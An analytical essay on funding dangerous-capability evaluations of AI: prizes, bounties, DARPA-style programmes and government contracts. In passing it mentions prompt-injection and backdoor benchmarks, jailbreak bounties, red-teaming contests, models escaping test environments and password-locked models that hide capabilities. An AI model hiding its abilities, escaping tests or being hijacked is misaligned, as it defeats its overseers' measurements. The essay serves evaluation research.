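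Prizes can also fail to attract the people with the best alternatives. The Royal Society of Arts, which gave honorary and cash awards, at first refused to reward patented inventions. In *Prestige and Profit*, Khan matched several thousand of its prizes with patent records and found that inventors of commercially valuable items usually took out a patent and ignored the prizes. A prize for evaluations also has to compete with other ways to earn money, since someone who can build a realistic hacking task can sell it to an AI developer as training material.

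Funders like prizes partly because entrants spend their own money. The $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight drew at least $100 million of private capital, and a $2 million prize for lunar landers drew $20 million. Kudymowa and colleagues guess that a large prize typically attracts 2 to 10 times its value, though they did not check the underlying figures and suspect that researchers have mostly studied the successes. Rich sponsors paid for rockets because they wanted publicity. The multiple would probably mean less in AI evaluation, because many evaluation teams are nonprofits and university groups that depend on a small number of philanthropies and governments. Much of the "private" money that a prize attracted would be another funder's grant.

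The benefit for talent may carry over better. Sigurdson (2021) compared scientists who took part in a 2005 US government race for self-driving cars with similar scientists who did not. Over the following ten years, participants had 31% more distinct co-authors per year and were more likely to publish with people from other disciplines. Participants chose to enter, so they may have been more outgoing or ambitious to begin with. But a field that needs security specialists to work with statisticians would benefit from even a much smaller effect.

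### How many entrants, and how many winners

Opening a prize to everyone can reduce each entrant's effort. In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (2011), Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani studied 9,661 contests on a software competition platform. When more people competed, each had less chance of winning and tried less hard, but it was more likely that somebody would find an exceptionally good solution. The gain outweighed the loss when nobody knew which approach would work, but not when the problem was more predictable.

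The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose entries' scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. On average, the best of 10 entries scores 1.54σ above the mean, and the best of 20 scores 1.87σ above it, so doubling the number of entrants gains

(1.87 − 1.54) × σ = 0.33σ

Doubling the field raises the expected best score by about 1.6 points on a routine problem, where the standard deviation of scores (σ) is 5 points, and by about 6.6 points on an open one, where σ is 20. If the extra competition also makes everyone's entry 3 points worse, the net effect is a lower best score on the routine problem and a higher one on the open problem.

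A prize for raising a model's suspiciously low score should be open to anyone, since an outsider might try something no evaluator has thought of. Kudymowa and colleagues describe a study of 166 scientific challenges posted online in which people whose expertise lay further from the problem were more likely to solve it. This is encouraging, given that funders struggle to attract such researchers through targeted calls. For a cyber range with a fixed specification, however, a funder would do better to invite three or four good teams.

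The funder must also decide how to divide the money. Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021), in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, ran a software contest with 184 participants and up to $15,000 in prize money. Some competed for a single prize, and others for the same total split among the ten best entries. The single prize produced more novel work.

But a funder whose tests keep becoming obsolete would probably run a contest every year. Hofstetter and colleagues (2017) also found that a single prize worked better in a one-off contest, but in successive contests, people who had won nothing the first time put in less effort the next time and their ideas were less original. Shared prizes therefore look better for a series. Neither study measured whether the entries were sound, which matters more than novelty in AI evaluation.

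### The Vesuvius Challenge

The eruption of Mount Vesuvius in AD 79 turned a library of papyrus scrolls in Herculaneum to charcoal. In 2023 the investor Nat Friedman and other donors offered more than $1 million for reading them from X-ray scans. Within nine months, contestants went from a couple of blotchy letters to 15 columns of text with more than 2,000 characters.

A single grand prize would have given every team a reason to keep its methods secret, so the organisers added smaller prizes along the way for tools that contestants shared with everyone. The smaller prizes also helped contestants cover their costs. Luke Farritor, who won a prize for finding the first letters, spent winnings on the computers that trained his part of the grand prize entry.

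Before software could detect ink in the scans, somebody had to trace the crumpled layers of papyrus through them by hand, which was slow. The organisers considered offering a prize for this work, but instead hired three full-time staff and published everything they produced. This was sensible because every team needed the traced layers, and more hours of work reliably produced more of them. Contestants tracing layers for a prize might have repeated each other's work or kept it from their rivals.

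Human baselines are the closest equivalent in AI evaluation. If ten teams enter a contest to build the best cyber test, few can afford $144,000 for experts, and those that can will each hire their own. An organiser could instead shortlist three entries, hire one group of professionals to attempt all three, and use the results to judge the tests.

The Vesuvius Challenge is only one case, and its circumstances favoured a prize. The computer scientist Brent Seales had already worked on the problem for about two decades with university and government money. Image-recognition models had also improved greatly, so publishing the scans with equal publicity but no prize might have achieved much of the same result. Scholars of ancient Greek could see that a winning entry contained text, but nobody can tell whether a test of biological weapons capability is valid just by looking at it.

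### Recognition prizes and SafeBench

Recognition prizes have the more impressive reported results. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) covered 405 prizes, awarded 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, and about 11,000 scientific topics. It compared each prizewinning topic with topics that had grown similarly before the prize. In the five to ten years after a prize, the winning topics had 40% more papers, 33% more citations and 37% more newcomers than the comparison topics, and retained 55% more of their existing researchers. Growth was stronger when the prize honoured recent work or came with money.

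Kudymowa and colleagues rely heavily on this study. It shows convincingly that prizewinning topics grow, but less convincingly that the prizes cause the growth. A committee of specialists knows about new instruments, unpublished results and which students are changing subject. It may honour a topic because it expects the topic to grow, and matching on past publications can't control for that foresight.

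Part of the growth may also be drawn from other topics. Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart (2018) found that researchers working close to a prizewinner's subject lost citations, except in fields that had previously attracted little attention. Validation of AI tests has attracted little attention, so an annual award for the best study of whether an existing test works would probably do little harm to researchers on nearby topics. The award would be cheap, but it might keep going to the same people. Ma and Uzzi (2018) found that, over more than a century, scientific prizes became increasingly concentrated in a small, closely connected group.

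SafeBench, a contest for AI safety benchmarks, had features of both kinds of prize. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, ran it with money from Schmidt Sciences and announced the results in April 2025. Nearly 100 entries competed for $250,000. Three won $50,000 each: Stanford's Cybench; AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack AI agents; and BackdoorLLM, which covers behaviour that an attacker has secretly trained into a model. Five others won $20,000 each, including CVE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can exploit 40 critical vulnerabilities in real web applications, according to the Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*.

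The prize money averaged about $2,500 per entry. No team would build a serious cyber benchmark for an expected $2,500, so other money must have paid for most of the work. Much of Cybench's funding can be traced to Open Philanthropy, which had given the Stanford group $2.9 million, about 58 times the prize. Governments were already using Cybench before SafeBench announced its winners. CVE-Bench came from Daniel Kang's group at Illinois, which also had an Open Philanthropy grant. For these two teams, SafeBench was in effect a recognition prize. It may have brought in some of the other entrants, but nobody has compared them with teams that didn't enter.

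The judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how much good would come from progress on it, and how easily others could evaluate its measurements. These are reasonable criteria, and a judge can apply them by reading a paper. Judging validity takes more work, because someone has to run the test, check the answers and compare the scores with evidence from outside the test.

Running a prize takes judges' time and money beyond the award itself. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes judging a three-day AI safety contest that drew 234 entries. The organisers expected judges to spend 20 to 30 minutes on each report, so reading every entry once would take 78 to 117 hours. Schipper judged eight reports and used a script to check for consistency, which showed that Schipper's standard had dropped by three quarters of a level along the way. The literary scholar Jim English,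 whom Kudymowa and colleagues quote, warns that a $50,000 prize can cost $500,000 or more a year to run once publicity and administration are included.

Contests are much cheaper to judge when the organiser holds back data that settle the result, as Netflix did. Stanford AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which closed on 30 November 2026, asked teams for software that predicts whether an AI system answered a benchmark question correctly. It scored them on unpublished answers with the Brier score:

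Brier score = average of (p − y)²

where *p* is the predicted probability of a correct answer, and *y* is 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong. Someone who always predicts 50% scores 0.25, and lower is better. The advertised rewards were a presentation and authorship of a paper, and the top ten teams had to publish their code. This is a good use of a contest, since better predictions could spare evaluators many expensive test runs. But a team could win by predicting a bad benchmark's scores perfectly, so the contest doesn't reveal which benchmarks are worth predicting.

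### A prize for inspecting AI companies

The largest recent prize in this area is for initiating "Independently Supervised Peer-Assisted" inspections between frontier AI companies. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises donations to work on humanity's long-term survival, says on its website that its partner company will pay $5 million to $20 million for this. The inspections would cover dangers that arise before a model's release, such as leaks from the company or a model breaking out of its test environment. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, will contribute at least $5 million, plus up to $5 million more at a rate of one dollar for every two from other funders, so reaching the full $20 million would take $10 million from others.

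In a Chinese news report on the prize, Yang (2026) describes three roles in an inspection. An independent non-governmental organisation with expertise in AI auditing starts and supervises it. The organisation hires a rival AI company to provide extra experts, computing power and AI systems. The inspected company agrees to the inspection to improve its security and earn trust.

A grant could pay an auditor's salaries but could not make two competing companies cooperate. The prize rewards whoever persuades them, so the funder does not have to guess who will. It also leaves the risk with the auditor, who will earn nothing for months of negotiation if either company refuses. An established auditor can afford that loss, but a small nonprofit would need to be confident of success or find another funder.

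The word "initiating" is a weakness because an AI company can turn down any auditor whose terms it dislikes, which gives an auditor that wants the prize a reason to propose an easy inspection. The rules would need to set minimum standards for access, staff time and publication. However, a prize for carrying out an inspection need not depend on what the inspection finds. This would fit the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, under which evaluators working inside AI companies should accept no reward that depends on their findings.

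IFP, a US think tank, has proposed philanthropically funded prizes for AI verification technology, with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in charge. Verification means checking that companies or countries are keeping their agreements about AI. Some of this technology should suit prizes well, because rival teams can try to defeat each other's devices and everyone can see whether they succeed.

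### Half a million dollars for hard questions

To build Humanity's Last Exam, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI offered prizes for individual expert questions that AI models could not answer. The prizes were $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, or $500,000 in total. Everyone whose question they accepted could also become a co-author. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed (*Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), and few grants could have recruited so many people from so many subjects so quickly.

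Contributors submitted each question to a set of leading models, and only questions that the models failed went to human reviewers. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions.

This filter also lets through mistakes. If a contributor's answer is wrong, a model that gives the right answer will seem to have failed. Suppose 5% of submissions had wrong answers and the models almost never matched them. Nearly all of these would pass, compared with 19% of submissions overall, so among the questions that passed, the share with wrong answers would be about

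5% ÷ 19% = 26%

The real figure could differ a lot, since contributors often revised a question and tried again. But even careful experts would have produced many flawed questions, and the reviewers had to catch them.

Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam missed many wrong answers. FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, checked the chemistry and biology questions using an AI research agent and human experts. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025) reported that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers (±3.7 percentage points). FutureHouse blamed the review process, which did not require reviewers to verify an explanation fully if that would take more than five minutes. The exam's makers commissioned their own review and put the figure for these subjects nearer 18%.

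The two estimates differ partly because they define a wrong answer differently, since experts disagree about some of these questions. Either error rate is high for a test of expert knowledge. If 18% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that answered every chemistry and biology question correctly would score only about 82% on them.

The makers had already tried to fix the exam with another bounty in early 2025, when they invited the public to report errors and cut the exam from 3,000 questions to 2,500. When FutureHouse did its check a few months later, it found many errors in chemistry and biology that the public had missed. Few people can tell that an answer in organometallic chemistry is wrong, and they have little reason to work through hundreds of questions to find one. A funder could have held back half of each $5,000 award until a second specialist had answered the question independently.

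Other evaluators have bought whole tasks this way. In December 2023 METR offered payments for ideas, written specifications and working versions of tasks that would take a skilled person hours or days. The UK AI Security Institute also used a bounty in 2024 to request evaluations and agent scaffolding. Paying separately for ideas and finished tasks makes sense because a security specialist may know what would make a realistic test but have no time to program it.

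These bounties recruit people who would never apply for a grant. But contributors submit what they already know how to build, so a funder might receive 30 tasks about breaking into websites and none about moving through a company's network, and then have to commission the missing ones. The funder also has to trust strangers not to publish the tasks or sell them to a developer.

### Paying people to find faults

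Bounties for finding faults in existing evaluations fit economic theory better than bounties for new tasks. But no good study has measured how well they work for AI evaluations, so the best evidence comes from software companies, which have long paid outsiders to report security flaws.

Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, examined three years of payments for flaws in two web browsers. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 in Firefox. Outsiders working for rewards found roughly a quarter of the flaws that each organisation fixed and announced. Finifter and colleagues judged the rewards cheaper than hiring full-time researchers to find the same flaws.

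Google varied its payments with the severity of the flaw, while Mozilla paid a flat $3,000. That may be why Google got more for its money, but the two browsers also differed in popularity and in how many flaws they had. Raising all payments does not seem to help much. In *Hacking for Good* (2021), Sridhar and Ng used data from HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, and estimated that a 10% increase in rewards brings only 1–2% more reports. Programmes also received fewer valid reports as they got older. A benchmark's makers might therefore do better to run a bounty for two months before release than to keep a small one open for years.

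A bounty programme can spend more on checking reports than on paying for them. The curl project, which makes a widely used data-transfer tool, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of poor reports, many written with AI. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that the share of reports describing a real vulnerability had fallen from over 15% to below 5%.

Suppose a cyber benchmark has 400 tasks, 60 of them faulty, and the funder pays $500 for each fault found. Bounties for all 60 would cost $30,000. The funder must also pay an expert $150 an hour to check the reports, at 15 minutes each. If 15% of reports are correct, finding all 60 faults means checking 400 reports, which costs $15,000. If only 5% are correct, it means checking 1,200, which costs $45,000. A small deposit, refunded for every honest report, would deter people from sending hundreds of guesses. AI models have improved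 since curl's makers gave up on bounties, so more of the reports may now be correct. But a funder could run such a model over the benchmark itself, as Wang and colleagues did, and pay bounties only for the faults it misses.

Somebody other than the benchmark's makers should judge reports of its faults. AI companies already reward outsiders for reporting jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper complains that the companies grade severity themselves, using inconsistent and opaque standards, and that their programmes almost always impose confidentiality terms that keep the flaw from governments and other developers indefinitely. A funder that pays for reports of faults in safety tests could require an independent judge and publication once a repair is ready.

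Public red-teaming contests, in which entrants compete to make AI systems break their rules, can draw a lot of effort from outsiders. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that entrants in one contest made 1.8 million attempts against 22 AI agents and succeeded more than 60,000 times. These results prove that the safeguards can fail, but they don't show how often that would happen in ordinary use, because entrants repeat whatever works. A funder running a contest to beat reported scores on biological or cyber tests would have to limit entry to vetted people and keep the winning methods private.

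When nobody reports a fault in a test, a funder cannot easily tell whether anyone looked for one. The University of Bern's ERROR project, which checks influential scientific papers, addresses this problem by paying reviewers a fee for each check and a bonus for any errors they find. A funder could do the same for the few tests that governments rely on most. It would then have a record of which tasks in those tests an expert had examined, including those where the expert found no errors.

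## Managed programmes and shared tests

In a managed programme, one person directs the research throughout and can change its course every few months, whereas a funder that offers a prize can do little during the contest except wait for entries. The usual model for such programmes is the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), founded in 1958. In the 1980s, DARPA also made shared tests the main way of judging AI research.

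### How a managed programme works

DARPA hires scientists and engineers as programme managers for a few years at a time. A manager frames a problem, picks teams to work on it, sets milestones, and moves money away from teams that miss them. Managers can ask outside experts about proposals but do not have to follow their advice. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) describes this authority and flexible administration as key elements of the model.

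In 2010 ARPA-E, the US energy department's version of DARPA, announced a programme on batteries for electric cars that shows what framing a problem involves. Lithium-ion battery systems typically cost $800 to $1,200 per kilowatt-hour at the time. ARPA-E set a target of $250 or less, with more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram. It divided $35 million among ten teams from companies, universities and national laboratories, and let each team choose its battery chemistry.

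Azoulay and colleagues think the model suits research that serves a practical mission, where the technology is near the start of its S-curve and the existing system is failing to turn good ideas into working technology. An S-curve is the common pattern in which performance improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. Dangerous capability evaluation meets these conditions fairly well, since governments need the results, the methods are immature, and the producers of good tests capture little of their value. The model suits routine retesting of new AI systems much less well.

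The power to stop projects helps only if early results indicate which projects will succeed. Suppose ten teams propose ways to validate a cyber range, and two would succeed. Funding all ten to the end at $1 million each costs $5 million per success. A manager could instead give every team $200,000, then give the four most promising teams another $800,000 each, for a total of $5.2 million. If each good team has an 80% chance of making the final four, the manager can expect 1.6 successes, at $3.25 million each. If the manager chooses no better than chance, the expected number falls to 0.8, at $6.5 million each, which is more than the cost per success of funding every team to the end.

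### What ARPA-E's records show

ARPA-E collects outside reviews of full proposals, but a programme director recommends which to fund, and the agency's head nearly always agrees. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) could therefore compare the directors' choices with the ones reviewers' scores would have produced.

About half of the projects won funding despite low scores from reviewers. Directors favoured proposals that divided the reviewers, especially if at least one championed them, and proposals that reviewers called "creative". On short-term measures, the low-scoring projects did as well on average as the others. This suggests that a funder loses little, at least at first, by letting one informed person back a divisive proposal. But nobody knows how the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected would have turned out,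 and the benefits of an unusual idea may appear too late for these measures to capture.

In *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) studied how ARPA-E managed projects after selecting them. Staff changed projects often, especially their timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce early results than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. Goldstein and Kearney take this as evidence that active management can make research funding more productive when the funder also accepts high risk at the start. However, ARPA-E did not make the cuts at random. Managers may well have cut the right projects, but the cuts themselves could also have caused some of the lack of early results.

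Another study compared ARPA-E-funded start-ups with rejected applicants and other clean-energy start-ups. Goldstein, one of the researchers, told Federal News Network that the ARPA-E companies had a good record of patentable inventions, but that not all of them survived commercially. In Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*, an ARPA-E spokesperson objected that the study left out start-ups that came from university research.

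The evidence on DARPA itself is weaker, because most studies of it are qualitative. Nobody knows what ordinary grants would have achieved with the money DARPA spent on the internet, the example its admirers cite. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) concluded that empowered directors and active management help create the conditions for success but do not ensure it, and that an agency without them would not necessarily fail. An evaluation funder could learn more by splitting a pool of acceptable proposals at random and letting a manager choose from one half and a review panel from the other.

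### How DARPA and NIST tested speech recognition

From the 1960s, before it controlled its AI research tightly, DARPA gave a few leading groups millions of dollars a year with few conditions, on the principle of funding people instead of projects. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) cites a history commissioned by DARPA, according to which managers in the 1980s often lacked the expertise to assess the work and judged it partly by how nervous the speakers seemed at meetings. When AI research did not produce what its leaders had promised, DARPA withdrew much of the money.

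There was already good reason to distrust the accuracy figures researchers reported for their own methods. In the early 1960s, two researchers at Bell Labs collected handwritten letters and digits from 50 people and used them to test other groups' character-recognition methods. One method with a reported accuracy of 78.4% reached 19.6% on the shared data (Orr and Kang, *AI as a Sport*, 2024).

In the mid-1980s DARPA began making shared tests a condition of funding. Koch and Peterson credit the idea to a programme manager named Allen Sears. Most other accounts credit Charles Wayne, who organised the first contest in 1987. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) argues that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time.

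An evaluation cycle began with a choice of task, such as transcribing sentences that people read aloud. The US standards institute, now called NIST, oversaw the collection of recordings and their correct transcripts. TIMIT, a collection that DARPA paid for, has ten sentences from each of 630 speakers, or about five hours of speech. For each evaluation, teams received some of the data to build their systems, and NIST kept the rest for the test. Every team then ran its system on the withheld recordings and submitted the output to NIST, which scored all the systems in the same way. The teams had to share their methods, and DARPA used the scores to decide whom to fund.

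The standard measure in speech recognition is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where *S* is the number of wrong words, *D* the number of missing words, *I* the number of extra words and *N* the number of words the person actually said. One TIMIT sentence is "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year." A system that hears "a" instead of "your" and misses "all" makes two errors in 11 words, a rate of 18%. The measure is crude, since it treats a lost "all" as seriously as a lost "suit".

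Even so, it settled a years-long debate. In 1987 Carnegie Mellon University entered a system based on hand-written rules. The company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings how likely different sequences of sounds and words are. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's won narrowly. The next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical approach won decisively.

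Funders could now see whether the research was progressing without having to trust the researchers. The teams benefited too. *Datasets*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, reports that some teams had objected to being tested twice a year but were soon testing themselves every hour. A few laboratories took part without any DARPA money.

A shared test of this kind is better at ranking systems than at measuring how good they are. *Datasets* describes how Recht and colleagues made new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model scored lower on the new images, a drop equivalent to about five years of progress, but models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones. DARPA mainly needed the ranking, because it wanted to find the best method, whereas an if-then commitment depends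 on a system's actual level of capability.

### One score and the narrowing of AI research

Koch and Peterson argue that the tests behind this progress later narrowed AI research. Most sciences judge work slowly and by several criteria, such as accuracy, simplicity and how much a theory explains. DARPA's tests replaced these with predictive accuracy on tasks that the funder had chosen. Researchers then had good reason to make small improvements to whichever method scored highest. In 2012 a large neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Bigger networks trained on more data kept raising scores after that, and the field converged on building them. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, in which one approach is productive but few others develop.

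They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, and read archives going back to the field's early decades. They also searched 90,000 papers, published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading AI venues, for keywords related to five approaches. The rate of new papers on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, rose sharply in 2013, while research on the other approaches stagnated. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power was the easiest option because it guaranteed at least some improvement.

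The publication counts show that the field narrowed, but not why. The other approaches lost share mostly because the rest of the field grew, and keyword counts miss ideas that researchers carried over into deep learning. The timing also fits poorly with a simple argument that shared tests narrowed the field, because these tests spread from the late 1980s and decision trees, Bayesian networks and several other methods flourished alongside them for about 25 years.

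Koch and Peterson answer that peer review and theory still counted for something in those years, and that no method could pull far ahead until researchers had fast graphics chips and huge datasets. Large technology companies then had the money to exploit both. A later version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes benchmarking and deep learning as reinforcing each other. So judging by one score was probably one cause among several, and it seems to have narrowed research mainly once spending more money reliably raised the score.

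One could reply that the narrowing was worth it. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, places benchmarks at the centre of deep learning's recent progress. Koch and Peterson largely agree. Before the shared tests, AI had plenty of ideas but no accepted way to choose between them. The best argument for the monoculture, they suggest, is that it has brought the field closer to general AI. The rapid gains on tests such as FrontierMath since they wrote strengthen that argument.

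However, a single test can steer a field away from the better method. Support vector machines did about as well as neural networks on the handwritten-digit tests of the 1990s, and *Datasets* gives this as one reason interest in neural networks declined. The advantage of neural networks became clear only on larger benchmarks such as ImageNet.

I expect narrowing to do more harm in dangerous capability evaluation than it did in speech recognition. Backing one method too heavily in a speech programme leads to a worse product. An evaluation programme that backs one kind of cyber test may leave another route to harm unmeasured, and nobody may notice until someone uses that route.

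### TREC, a test that researchers also tested

In 1992 DARPA and NIST started the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly test of systems that search large collections of documents. NIST gives the teams a collection and a set of search topics, often 50, and each system returns a ranked list of documents for every topic. Nobody can read the whole collection, so NIST pools the documents near the top of the teams' lists, has human assessors judge which of them are relevant, and counts all other documents as irrelevant.

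This method has two obvious weaknesses, and researchers studied both. One is that assessors disagree. Voorhees (1998), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, had further assessors judge the same documents. The sets that two assessors considered relevant overlapped by less than half on average. But changing the assessor hardly affected the order of the systems. Voorhees measured this with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings:

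τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The average was about 0.94, which means that about 97% of pairs of systems kept their order.

The other weakness is that the pool misses relevant documents. *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (Zobel, 1998) found that it missed many, but that comparisons between systems were still reliable. People who used TREC therefore knew which conclusions the test could support, and few makers of dangerous capability tests can tell their users that.

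*Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) estimates that researchers gained between $3.35 and $5.07 for every dollar that NIST and its partners spent on TREC. The estimate relies heavily on what TREC's users said it was worth to them, and there is no similar field without a TREC for comparison. The exact ratio is therefore doubtful, but sharing one well-maintained test probably cost much less than having every laboratory build its own.

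TREC also outlasted the managers who started it, because NIST is a permanent institution. A manager with a three-year term should find a permanent institution to run a test before paying anyone to build it.

NIST has also let outsiders take part in a closed programme. Its *OpenASR20 Challenge Evaluation Plan* describes a yearly test that ran alongside a language programme at IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency. The test was smaller and simpler than the programme's own, and anyone could enter. An evaluation funder could similarly open a simple cyber range to everyone and keep its most realistic attacks for vetted teams.

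### AI Forge and ARIA

DARPA and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a joint programme, AI Forge, in June 2026. It covers interpretability (understanding why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping a model within set limits) and robustness against deliberate attacks. The research problems draw on a workshop DARPA held in January with eight leading AI companies (DARPA, 2026). *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026) reports 15 problems and awards of $750,000 to $3 million. In August, the programme's online forum, described in GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, listed 129 participating institutions but no open challenges or active projects, so there were no results to judge.

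AI Forge does not focus on dangerous capabilities, but some of its work will need good measurement. NSF wants the research on control to provide "strong, verifiable evidence" that a model's behaviour is bounded and reliable, and somebody will have to decide what counts. The companies' involvement should keep the problems realistic and may help universities get access to models, but it could also lead the programme to leave out awkward questions. DARPA's *AI Forge* page presents faster adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies as an expected benefit, and a manager whose programme has to speed up adoption may prefer reassuring measurements to alarming ones.

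The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which began work in 2023, gives its programme directors powers similar to those of DARPA's managers. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to develop mathematical guarantees that an AI system will stay within specified limits. Such a guarantee could be stronger than any test, because testers can try only some of the situations a system might meet. But the proof applies to a mathematical description of, for example, a power grid. Engineers still have to check that the description matches the real grid, which is again a problem of validity.

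### Milestones for a valid measurement

Milestones should concern how accurate the test is. A manager who copied the speech programme too closely might instead ask teams to raise an AI agent's success rate on a cyber range from 30% to 60%. Part of that work would be useful elicitation, but the rest would go into making the agent better at hacking, and none of it would show whether the range measures anything important.

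NIST could score speech systems because it had the correct transcripts. Evaluators can create a partial equivalent by preparing models whose abilities they already know. An independent body could take a model that completes 60% of the tasks on a range and train it to fail unless the prompt contains a secret password. Evaluation teams would receive the locked model without the password and estimate how well it could perform with the best elicitation.

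Each team could give a range that it believes has a 90% chance of containing the true figure. Statisticians grade such answers with the interval score, where lower is better:

score = width of the range + 20 × distance from the range to the true figure

The distance is zero if the true figure lies inside the range. If the true figure is 60%, a team that answers 20–40% scores 20 + 20 × 20 = 420, while a team that answers 30–70% scores 40. Narrowing the range improves a team's score, but the penalty for missing the true figure is much heavier.

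A three-year programme on cyber ranges might then have these milestones.

| Month | Milestone | If the team misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Two teams test the same model separately, and their scores agree within the stated errors | Repair the protocol before adding tasks |
| 12 | The team's 90% ranges contain the true figure for at least eight of ten locked models | Move money to teams with better elicitation |
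| 24 | Scores on the range predict performance on a realistic network better than a general-capability benchmark does | Redesign the range or end the project |
| 36 | A permanent institution can run the test without its designers | Hold back the last payment |

A team whose ranges contain the truth 90% of the time would pass the second milestone 93% of the time. An overconfident team whose ranges contain it only half the time would pass about 5% of the time. A team could pass by always answering 0–100%, so the manager needs the interval score as well.

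Locked models are an imperfect substitute for real ones, because a password trained into a model may be easier to get around than a naturally occurring weakness or a model's own strategy for hiding what it can do. Teams might also learn to recognise the type of lock instead of getting better at elicitation, so the independent body would need to change it each year. Passing this test would be only moderate evidence for an evaluation method, though failing it would be strong evidence against the method.

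The third milestone is the most important. It is also the hardest to meet, because it needs a realistic network, professional attackers and enough different models to reveal a pattern. The manager should keep at least two different designs going until its results are in, even if one looks better after a year. This costs more, but it guards against the early convergence that Koch and Peterson describe.

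The manager should not know the passwords, because someone who has spent two years backing a team will want it to succeed. DARPA avoided this problem in its speech programme by leaving the scoring to NIST.

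## Research contracts and government purchasing

A government that only wants someone to run an existing test on each new model can order the work under a research contract, without a programme manager. *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2021) reports that in 2015 the US government awarded businesses $39 billion in research and development contracts and $4 billion in grants. According to *Workload and R&D procurement* (2022), such contracts mainly aim to get the agency something it can use. Any benefit to the wider field therefore depends on what the contract requires.

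### From specification to payment

The buyer specifies what it wants and by when, and suppliers bid. In July 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) hired Rethink Priorities UK to help its AI Security Institute (AISI) study cyber and autonomous capabilities. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) lists a contract value of £5 million and 18 bids. Quality counted for 70% of the marks, price for 20% and social value for 10%.

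These weights affect how much care a bidder can afford. Suppose one team bids £5 million and another £4 million, and the buyer uses a common formula that gives the cheapest bid all 20 price marks and other bids a proportional share. The dearer bid gets

20 × (4 ÷ 5) = 16 marks

A bidder that charges 25% more loses four marks on price, but it can recover them by scoring about six points higher, out of 100, on quality. A team could therefore include a proper human baseline, charge 25% more and still win. For a £950,000 contract for chemistry and biology tests, however, AISI listed price as the award criterion. A buyer that chooses on price has to set the quality in the specification, and AISI promised detailed guidance on every question, grading rubric and expert baseline it ordered.

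After the two sides sign, the supplier delivers the work in stages, and the buyer checks each delivery against the specification before accepting and paying for it. The contract determines who may use, adapt and publish the results.

What anyone learns from a contract depends largely on its specification. If it calls for 200 virology questions, the buyer learns how models do on those questions. A supplier that notices the scores merely track general knowledge is not paid to investigate, and may worry about losing the next order if it raises the problem.

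Governments can easily end up ordering quantity, since tests are as easy to count in a contract as in a call for proposals. DSIT (2025) sought a contractor to administer a fund for outside evaluations, with the aim of "massively" increasing the number in AISI's collection. Smarter Society received the contract, worth £2.3 million, according to DSIT's *AISI Evaluation Sourcing Fund Administration*. AISI may well have needed tests in neglected areas, but governments can also buy criticism if they specify it in the contract. DSIT's *Commissioned Review of AISI’s Risk Assessment Methodologies* concerns an outside review that cost about £64,000, less than 3% of the value of the fund contract.

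### Specified and open competitions in the US Air Force

The best evidence on how tightly to specify research comes from the US Air Force. In *Opening Up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025) studied its awards to small businesses. These are small research contracts that can lead to much larger military orders. Most of the competitions specified a narrow need, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From May 2018 the Air Force also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought it might need.

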